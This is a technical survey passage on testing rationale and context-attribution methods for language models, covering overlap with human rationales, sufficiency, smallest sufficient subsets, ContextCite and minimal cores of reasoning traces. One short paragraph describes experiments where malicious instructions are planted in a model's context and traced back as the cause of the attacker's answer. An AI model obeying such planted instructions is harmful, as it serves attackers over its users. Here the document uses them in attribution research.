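The dataset has 107 passages, none of which contains the missing word earlier in the text. The human rationales average 6.0 words. Two sets of annotators independently chose rationales for 15 per cent of the passages, or about 16, and their agreement was κ = .63. Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two people each choose six words from a 75-word passage, a κ of .63 means they chose about four of the same words, including the one that the rules require.

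*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2022 benchmark for models that fill in masked words, also requires rationales that are sufficient for people and contain nothing unnecessary. Its annotators rely on intuition, and senior annotators score their work. The Lambada procedure has the advantage of testing sufficiency with a real guess, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest rationale, because a useless word stays in if the selector ranks it third.

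### Measuring overlap

Let $A$ be a method's rationale and $B$ the human one. Vafa and colleagues use two measures:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Intersection-over-union (IOU) is the number of tokens in both the rationale and the human annotation, divided by the number in at least one of them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the rationale's tokens that are in the annotation) and recall (the share of the annotation's tokens that are in the rationale).

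Suppose a person marks "Court", "rejected", "challenge" and the final "the" in the Supreme Court sentence. The greedy rationale has "Supreme" instead of "rejected". The two rationales share three words and contain five different words between them, so IOU is 3/5 and F1 is 6/8. The table adds two trivial rationales for comparison.

| Rationale | Words | Shared with the person | IOU | F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
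| Greedy | 4 | 3 | .60 | .75 | .58 |
| Whole context | 10 | 4 | .40 | .57 | .00 |
| Last word only | 1 | 1 | .25 | .40 | .29 |

F1 ignores chance agreement and depends on how much of the text people mark. Marking the whole context as the rationale therefore scores an F1 of .57 but a κ of 0. Brandl and Eberle (2024) prefer κ for this reason in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*.

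### Results on Lambada

The table shows how closely rationales from the fine-tuned GPT-2 matched the human ones.

| Method | Mean length in tokens | IOU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | .25 | .35 |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 48.7 | .20 | .28 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | .15 | .25 |
| Gradient norms | 60.2 | .14 | .22 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.8 | .12 | .21 |
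| Gradient times embedding | 68.3 | .12 | .21 |
| Attention rollout | 73.9 | .11 | .19 |

Greedy rationales agree best with people, but the scores are low. Two people who each choose six words and agree on four have an F1 of about .67, almost twice the greedy score. Part of the overlap comes from the rules, which put the word before the missing one in every human and model rationale. If no word splits into several tokens, that word alone would have an intersection over union of about .17 and an F1 of about .29 against a six-word human rationale. These scores are higher than those of five of the six attribution methods on both measures, although one word would hardly ever be sufficient.

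Greedy rationales are about three times as long as the human ones. GPT-2 may need more context than a person does, or the search may have missed shorter subsets. The conditions also differ because a person could succeed with a synonym, while the model has to produce an exact token. Vafa and colleagues used all 107 passages and don't describe removing those where GPT-2 predicts a different last word. If the search had to recover the human word on such a passage, it might have found no sufficient subset and returned the entire context.

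However, Vafa and colleagues report that after five tokens, averaged attention agrees with people better than greedy rationalization does on both measures. They don't give the scores, but a hypothetical example shows how the order can reverse when full rationales are compared. Suppose the human rationale has six tokens and a ranking's first five tokens include four of them. IOU is 4/7, or .57, and F1 is .73. If the model needs 48 tokens from this ranking to recover its original prediction, the rationale may well contain all six human tokens, but IOU falls to .13 and F1 to .22.

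Overlap between the first five tokens and the human annotations tests how a method ranks tokens, while overlap for the full rationale also depends on when the method can stop adding them. The five-token result favours attention and is useful if the goal is to show users a few relevant words. It doesn't help someone who needs a sufficient subset, so testers should report both overlaps.

### German–English word alignments

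For translation, Vafa and colleagues compared rationales with 500 human-labelled alignments, which link each English word to the German words it translates. The labels distinguish sure links $S$ from possible links $P$, which include the sure ones. If $A$ is the set of links that a method proposes, the alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|},$$

and lower is better. First-token accuracy is the share of words for which the first source token a method adds belongs to the human alignment.

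| Method | Source tokens | AER | IOU | F1 | First-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 4.9 | .78 | .40 | .24 | .64 |
| Gradient norms | 10.2 | .82 | .30 | .16 | .63 |
| Attention, averaged | 10.7 | .82 | .32 | .15 | .66 |

As on Lambada, averaged attention starts slightly better, and greedy rationalization agrees better with people once the rationale has to be sufficient.

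Rationales and alignments have different purposes, so an error rate of .78 that would be terrible for an alignment system is not necessarily bad for rationales. If an English word translates one German word and the model needs four more German tokens to predict it, the rationale contains the right word but its F1 is only .33. Some English words have no alignment, so every source token in their rationales counts as an error. The rationales also explain the words of a reference translation, which may differ from the words the model would have generated.

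F1 is lower than IOU in every row, but for any single pair of sets, F1 equals 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), so it can't be lower than IOU. The two columns probably use different averages, such as a mean over words for IOU and one pooled count for F1. Comparisons within a column remain valid.

### ERASER's human labels

Most annotated rationales are for classifiers. The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues collects seven such datasets.

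| Dataset | Task | Mean length in tokens | Share of text marked | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | findings of clinical trials | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions | 3,583 | 6.6% | .62 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | .71 |
| FEVER | checking claims | 327 | 20.0% | .85 |
| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 303 | 17.4% | .73 |
| CoS-E | common-sense questions | 28 | 26.6% | .62 |
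| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 27.3% | .74 |

Agreement is fairly high, but for BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, κ measures each annotator's agreement with the majority vote, which is an easier standard than agreement between two individuals. The FEVER value comes from only 24 documents.

How much text annotators mark depends on their instructions. The original film-review annotators, who did not have to mark all the evidence, marked 7 per cent of the text in the validation reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence, the share was 19 per cent. For clinical trials, the share rose from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. Low overlap with these fuller labels may therefore mean only that the rationale leaves out redundant evidence.

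ERASER measures agreement with human annotations using token-level F1 and a second F1 that counts a predicted passage as correct if its IOU with a human one exceeds .5. For rankings, it uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the tokens people marked are ranked first. On this ranking measure, attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. On CoS-E, even a random ranking agreed with people better than LIME did (.594 against .544). But LIME had better sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores than attention on all seven datasets, so choosing a method by its agreement with people would often have meant choosing the one with worse faithfulness scores.

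### Are human rationales sufficient for a model?

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) gave models only the words that people had marked, using six datasets, four of them from ERASER. These rationales were often insufficient. With RoBERTa, the probability of the original prediction fell by an average of .23 on e-SNLI and .15 on MultiRC, counting any increase as zero. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler and less accurate.

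Sometimes the annotator missed necessary words. For a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the annotator did not mark the album's title, and RoBERTa lost almost all its confidence. In other cases the model failed on words that were enough for a person, such as "sits" and "laying" in two conflicting descriptions of a man on a couch.

Human rationales can also contain more than a model needs. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from them, sufficiency fell only slowly on film reviews, short review snippets and personal attacks, which suggests that many of the marked words were redundant.

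On MultiRC, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the human rationale, even though its confidence in its original predictions fell. These results are compatible because the marked words may correct a wrong prediction. A rationale that does this is good evidence for the correct answer but isn't sufficient for the model's original prediction.

Human rationales may test as insufficient partly because the model isn't used to seeing partial texts. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) argues that testing with a model trained only on complete texts underestimates how sufficient human rationales are, while testing with a model adapted to rationales overestimates it. The overestimate can happen because human rationales can encode the label too. For example, people marked almost nothing in the harmless comments of the personal-attack dataset, so a model trained on rationales could learn that an empty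 input means "no attack".

In 2025 Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency also varies between models given the same annotations. Across their datasets, BERT was generally less confident with the human rationale alone than with the full text, while ModernBERT was generally more confident. On a hate-speech dataset, all four models did better with every word that any annotator had marked than with only the words that all annotators had marked, so the disputed words evidently carried information.

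Human rationales were also unreliable as a training aid. Directing a model's attention to the words annotators had marked improved the average result in six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The most promising case was BERT's detection of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics.

Brandl and Eberle tested larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, by asking them to pick out the words behind their own correct answers. Agreement with human annotators was κ = .4 to .6 on most English film-review sentences, but only .12 to .24 on claims about climate change, where the annotators agreed with each other at .36. In two of the tasks, masking the words the models chose affected the answer at least as much as masking the words people chose, especially in the first tenth of the text masked. This test measures the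 effect of removing words, so it doesn't show that either set is sufficient.

### When a good rationale should disagree with people

The main objection to human annotations is that a faithful rationale for a flawed model should disagree with them. Suppose a classifier has learned to rate a film by an actor's name. The correct rationale is the name, but a person would mark the word "wonderful". A method that wrongly returns "wonderful" gets a perfect score, and one that returns the name gets zero. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the problem to the annotations being independent of the model. The annotation stays the same if testers replace the classifier with one that reads the whole review.

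Low agreement between extracted rationales and human annotations is ambiguous. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an explanation may look unreasonable because of a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. Low agreement can also reflect the choice of annotator. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that people from different backgrounds explain the same hate-speech label differently, and that a doctor may reject a medical explanation that convinces a layperson. It recommends accepting several valid references instead of one.

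Annotations can still help improve explanations for their readers. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges preferred the explanations of a text classifier whose attention had been trained on human rationales. However, agreement with human rationales is weaker evidence about such a model's reasoning, because the training directly rewarded that agreement. Annotations can also help identify predictions worth investigating. If a rationale contains none of the words that people needed, a tester can change those words and see whether the prediction changes.

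Annotations can also help with the smallest-subset objective, even if people don't know how the model works. A tester can give the model only the human rationale and check whether its original prediction returns, which takes one run per passage. If it does, the smallest sufficient subset has at most as many tokens as that rationale. For example, if the greedy rationale for a Lambada passage has 18 tokens and a six-token human rationale is also sufficient, the greedy one is at least three times as long as necessary. Vafa and colleagues don't report this check, but their published annotations make it possible on all 107 passages, including those too long for an exhaustive search.

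## Extending the test to long contexts and whole responses

Most of the tests so far evaluate explanations of a single token or label predicted from a fairly short text. Users of current language models often want to explain a whole paragraph that a model wrote given several documents. The smallest-subset objective still applies, but testers first have to decide what counts as one element of the subset and what it means for a paragraph to stay the same.

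### Units, targets and access

Searching thousands of tokens one by one takes too long, so testers usually search over sentences, paragraphs or documents instead. Deleting whole sentences also leaves fairly natural text, so the inputs are less out-of-distribution, although a remaining sentence may begin with "He" after the sentence that named him is gone. But the result is coarser. A five-sentence rationale of 125 tokens may be sufficient because of only six of its tokens.

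The target determines what a test of sufficiency has to check.

| Target | A subset is sufficient if | One test needs |
|---|---|---|
| One token | the token is still the top prediction | one run |
| The exact response | every token of the response is still the top prediction, given the response so far | one run |
| The response's log-probability | it falls by no more than a chosen amount | one run and access to probabilities |
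| The final answer | a newly written response reaches the same answer | a complete generation, but only text access |

Requiring the exact response is very strict. If each of 100 tokens independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying the same, the whole response stays the same only 37 per cent of the time, and most of the failures may be changes of wording. Comparing log-probability is less strict, but the total doesn't show where the loss occurred. A drop of 5 could mean that every one of 100 tokens became about 5 per cent less likely, or that one crucial name fell from near certainty to below 1 per cent. Requiring only the same final answer is often closest to what users care about, but it leaves the rest of the response untested.

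A tester who explains only the third sentence of a response normally leaves the first two in the model's input. If those sentences already mention Tokyo, the model may repeat it without any text from the documents.

Text-only access restricts the search as well as the target. Greedy rationalization needs probabilities to choose its first sentence, because nearly every sentence fails a pass-or-fail test on its own, which leaves no basis for preferring one. A deletion search can work with text alone because it starts from a context that passes.

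The choice of token also affects how large the subsets look. *Short-Context Dominance* measured the shortest sufficient run of final tokens in government reports, meeting transcripts, book chapters and shorter texts, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For 75 to 80 per cent of predictions in texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. This result covers only predictions that the model got right with confidence on the full text, so it excludes harder ones. When the shortened context also had to closely reproduce the model's whole output distribution, the required lengths were spread much more evenly, and some predictions needed nearly the entire text. A tester who picks tokens at random from a long document will therefore find mostly short rationales near the end of the context, and will learn little about how the model uses the beginning.

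### The number of model runs

Suppose a context has 200 sentences of 25 tokens each, the question has 20 tokens, the response has 100, and greedy search finds a sufficient subset of five sentences. The search tests the empty context, then 200 single sentences, then 199 contexts of two sentences, and so on, for 1 + 200 + 199 + 198 + 197 + 196 = 991 runs. Because these contexts have at most five sentences, the search processes about as many tokens as 38 runs on the full context.

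| Procedure | Runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, up to five sentences | 991 | 193,000 |
| Backward selection | 20,100 | 69 million |
| Ruling out every subset of up to four sentences | 66 million | 14 billion |

At ten runs per second, ruling out the smaller subsets would take 76 days. An approximation ratio is therefore impractical to compute for most long contexts, even with sentences as units. If the target is the final answer, the model also has to generate new text token by token for each test, which takes much longer than scoring an existing response.

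### Scoring sentences with ContextCite

Context attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to a response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) distinguishes sources that caused a statement from sources that support it. If a model garbles a fact from a document, the sentence with that fact caused the false statement without supporting it. The method looks for causes and works much like LIME. It splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and creates $n$ reduced contexts by keeping each source with probability 1/2. The vector $v_i$ marks which sources are in the $i$-th reduced context, and $f(v_i)$ is the probability of the original response given that context. The scores are the weights $w$ of a linear model fitted to the results.

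The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)} - b - w^\top v_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

The method fits log-odds instead of probabilities because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1. The LASSO penalty pushes most weights to zero. This suits responses that depend on few sentences and lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to token attribution, with $\lambda$ set to 0.01.

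In the four-token example, the linear model fitted to all 16 subsets without the penalty gives b a weight of 1.42, c 1.40, a 1.09 and d 0.20. The top two tokens, b and c, form the smallest sufficient subset, which greedy rationalization misses. But the linear model predicts a probability of .55 for ab, whose true value is .45, and it predicts that eight subsets are sufficient when only four are. A tester can use the weights to decide the order in which to add sentences, but has to check each subset on the language model itself.

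Such a ranking could shorten the search on the 200-sentence context. If 32 random removals were again enough to rank the sentences, adding the top five one at a time and then trying to delete each would bring the total to about 42 runs, compared with 991 for greedy search. The model would still process about 86,000 tokens, a little under half as many as in greedy search, because each random context contains about 100 sentences.

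### What the tests of context attribution measure

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: two of questions about Wikipedia text and one of news summaries. Their first measure is the drop in log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources, for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q),$$

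where $R$ is the response, $C$ the context and $Q$ the question. This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, so it too can favour an insufficient subset over the smallest sufficient one.

The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, checks whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. The tester adds up the scores of the sources that remain in each reduced context, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. This tests the scores on many subsets, but almost all of them are large. With 98 sentences, about 95 per cent of random contexts keep between 40 and 58, while a rationale might keep five. Vafa and colleagues rejected uniform sampling for training for the same reason. The correlation can also be high when some judgments of sufficiency are wrong. Over the 16 subsets of the four-token example, it is .92, even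 though the linear model is wrong about four of them.

On both measures, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat attention, gradient norms, text similarity and removing one source at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

A third experiment comes closest to testing sufficiency. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the top-ranked sources and had Llama-3-8B answer the question again. These answers agreed more closely with the correct ones than its full-context answers did, both with 2 to 16 sources on one dataset and with 8 to 128 on another. This is useful for improving answers, but it measures correctness rather than whether the model repeated its original answer. The improvement means that some answers changed, and for those questions the selected sources were not sufficient for the original answer. Comparing the new answers with the original ones would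 test sufficiency directly.

The ContextCite paper also describes tests with malicious instructions planted in the context, where ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. Testers could then delete everything except the planted sentence and the question. If the model still gives the attacker's answer, that sentence is a sufficient subset of size one.

### Token-level scores from nearest neighbours

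TokenShapley, the nearest-neighbour method of Xiao and colleagues, scores individual tokens. For each token of the response, it searches the context for passages that resemble the text before that token, and checks whether the same token follows them.

TokenShapley's formula can give a positive score only to context tokens identical to the response token. If a document says "Japan" and the model answers "Tokyo" from memory, "Japan" gets no positive score, although the smallest sufficient subset may consist of that word. TokenShapley is better suited to finding where a model copied a name or number from.

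On QuoteSum, where annotators marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley chose the right passage for 91 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model. On questions about Wikipedia pages, its five top-ranked sentences agreed with the labelled answer about as well as ContextCite's (F1 of .417 and .412). Removing its top sentences from news articles lowered the log-probability of Llama-3's summaries by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 random removals. None of these tests keeps only the selected text, so they do not show whether that text is sufficient.

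### Estimating every leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of a source is the change in the model's output when only that source is removed. Measuring the effect of every source takes one run per source, each on a nearly complete context. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by scoring large blocks before the parts inside them and by using a smaller model as a proxy. The smaller the proxy, the less its scores agree with the target model's.

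Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that far fewer runs can suffice under certain conditions. They let each token be partly switched off, by an amount between 0 and 1, through a continuous mask on attention. The output $\phi$ then becomes a smooth function that they can expand in a Taylor series around the full prompt. Their stability condition requires the terms of the series to shrink quickly. For degree $r$ and every $B > 0$, the size of the coefficients must satisfy

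$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

with $\alpha(B)$ not growing with the length of the prompt.

One backward pass gives the first-order effect of every token exactly. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms by differentiating that backward pass along random directions, and it measures the tokens with the most uncertain estimates directly. To get every effect within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

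$$\min\Big\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\Big\}$$

evaluations for $n$ tokens. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of .01 gives about 215 evaluations, whether the prompt has 5,000 tokens or 500,000. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm of this general kind can do better by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the method needs access to the model's internals. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with a small retrieval task and found that the coefficients shrank as the theory requires.

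Even exact leave-one-out effects only describe contexts with one token missing, while a rationale of five sentences out of 200 leaves out 195. In the four-token example, the effects happen to be enough. Removing b or c lowers the probability by .44 or .43, while removing a or d lowers it by only .12 or .05, so b and c rank first. But the effects fail when a context repeats its evidence. Suppose a context contains two identical passages, and either one alone is enough to raise the log-odds of the answer from −2 to 3. Removing just one changes nothing, so both effects are zero, and a tester might delete both passages. ContextCite's linear fit, without the penalty, gives each passage a weight of 2.5.

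RISE, the method of Sengupta and colleagues, deals with such repetition by crediting a unit only with what it adds to the others. For a context unit $C_i$ and the model's next-token distribution $\hat T$, it calculates the conditional mutual information

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, \hat T \mid C_{\setminus i}),$$

and divides it by the sum over all units to get the score. Sengupta and colleagues state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. This cannot hold in general, because it conflicts with their own result that exact duplicates both score zero. If only one passage is informative, its score is close to 1, and adding a copy of it reduces the score to zero. A low RISE score therefore means that a unit is replaceable. For finding a small sufficient subset, testers need to delete one unit at a time and recalculate the scores after each deletion, which would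 keep the last remaining copy.

### Answers the model already knows

If a model gives the same answer without the documents, the smallest sufficient subset of the context is empty. Greedy search detects this if it tests the empty context before adding anything. An attribution method still ranks the sentences, and the top one may look like the basis for the answer.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from texts they used to fine-tune the model and three from texts they held back. Before fine-tuning, they measured accuracy with no context, with the full context, with only the top $k$ passages, and with those passages removed. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B with $k = 3$, as shares of the accuracy the full context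 adds. The last column compares the rankings before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Method | Gain kept with the top three only | Gain lost without the top three | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | .78 | .19 | .56 |
| TokenShapley | .84 | .24 | .46 |
| AttriBoT | .78 | .24 | .47 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | .44 | .37 |

TracLLM combines a search over the context with leave-one-out scores. Its top three passages recovered the whole gain, but removing them lost less than half of it, so the other three passages must have carried much of the same information. A test that only removes passages would have underrated this selection. However, the first column lacks a control, because Trinh and colleagues do not report how well three random passages, which are also half of the context, would do. The column also shows only average accuracy, which can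 stay the same while individual answers change.

After fine-tuning, the rankings changed considerably for every method and model, with agreement ranging from .34 to .56. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned the same facts. That standard is reasonable if the scores are meant to help users verify an answer, but it is wrong for the smallest-subset objective. Under that objective, a method should stop selecting a passage if fine-tuning makes it unnecessary for the model's answer.

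Trinh and colleagues also adapted the scores to predict which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A user therefore cannot tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or repeated what the model had already learned. Running the model once on the question without any context gives part of this information. Testers should report how often the empty context is sufficient, and give average subset sizes with and without those cases.

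### Subset sizes on current models

Some work from 2026 searches for sufficient subsets directly, mostly by deletion. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a prompt's worked example of turning programming requests into logical formulas. They relied only on the text that models returned, and counted a shortened version as sufficient if the model produced the same formulas as before on two test inputs, and again when they repeated the test.

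They used delta debugging, a method that programmers developed to isolate the part of an input that triggers a bug:

1. Split the text into two segments, and test each alone. If one is sufficient, continue with it.
2. Otherwise, test the text with each segment removed, and continue with any remainder that is sufficient.
3. If nothing works, split the text into twice as many segments and repeat, until the segments are single units.

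When the necessary text is all in one place, this search can discard half of the context at a time. As with other deletion searches, it guarantees only that no single remaining unit can be removed without making the subset insufficient.

The procedure removed an average of 65 per cent of the example's 1,749 characters across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two sampling temperatures. The share ranged from 38 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, which needed 223 characters. Larger models tended to need less, but model family explained more of the variation than size did. These figures come from one prompt, so they are better evidence of differences between models than of how much of a typical prompt is unnecessary.

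Alfageeh and colleagues then ran each model ten times on its own shortened prompt. At temperature 0, two of the six models sometimes failed to reproduce the original output, even though their prompts had passed the repeated test during the search. A text-only search may therefore need more than two repetitions per test. The shortened prompts did not always work for other models. At temperature 0, 22 of 30 transfers produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78 per cent, and the prompt from Qwen-2.5-32B worked for no other model.

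*Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting a selection of code as sufficient if the model can write a patch from it that passes the software's tests, even if the patch differs from the original. Its search also stops once removing any single element would make the selection insufficient, because finding the smallest sufficient subset would take too long.

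### Minimal cores of reasoning traces

The context can also be text that the model wrote itself. Chowdhury and Manocha divide a reasoning trace into steps and look for the minimal core, the smallest set of steps that, together with the question, still leads the model to the same answer. Their search starts with the complete trace and tests the deletion of each remaining step in every round. Of the deletions that preserve the answer, it makes the one that does the least harm, as measured by likelihood or a substitute score. It stops when every deletion would change the answer. Unlike Carter and colleagues' backward selection, it doesn't continue past that point, so it can miss smaller subsets that also preserve the answer.

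They tested four models, including GPT-5, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The average trace had 9.9 steps and the average core 5.3. In traces for easy questions, 58 per cent of the steps could be removed, compared with 34 per cent for hard questions. The removable share was also higher when each step was a sentence (51 per cent) than when it was a paragraph (33 per cent).

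The remaining steps preserved the answer in only 86 per cent of cases. This is odd, since the algorithm allows a deletion only if the answer stays the same, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that its result is always sufficient. They don't explain the gap. Random variation in the answers could be responsible, as it may have been for the shortened prompts.

The choice of steps matters. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same at fixed levels of deletion, averaged over four of the datasets.

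| Steps removed | Random | Ranked once by leave-one-out effect | Greedy deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | .57 | .77 | .84 |
| 50% | .47 | .70 | .79 |

Other models also gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time with only the cores, compared with 88 per cent with the complete trace and 64 per cent with the same number of random steps.

We don't know how close the cores are to the smallest possible size, but it would be easy to find out, because a ten-step trace has only 1,024 subsets and greedy deletion already tests up to 55 of them. One published example suggests that the cores could be much larger than necessary. The question gives $a + b = 10$ and $ab = 21$ and asks for $a^2 + b^2$. The core has three of the trace's six steps, but one step of the trace ends with "100 − 42 = 58", which is the answer. A capable model could almost certainly answer from that step alone, and probably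 from the question alone.

Chowdhury and Manocha do not report how often the models give the same answer with no trace. Without this baseline, a core of five steps may mean either that the model needs all five or that the search stopped too early on a question that needs none. Steps that state the answer create a similar problem, because keeping one lets the model copy the result without using the reasoning. Removing the answer from every step before the search would make the core more informative.

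Steps outside the core may still have helped the model when it wrote the trace, even if the core is exact. The search deletes steps from a finished trace, so the remaining steps still contain anything the model derived from the deleted ones. For example, a failed attempt in step 2 may have led the model to the method in step 3, but step 2 is no longer needed once step 3 is written. To test for this, researchers could delete a step as soon as the model has written it, let the model continue, and see whether it still finds the solution.
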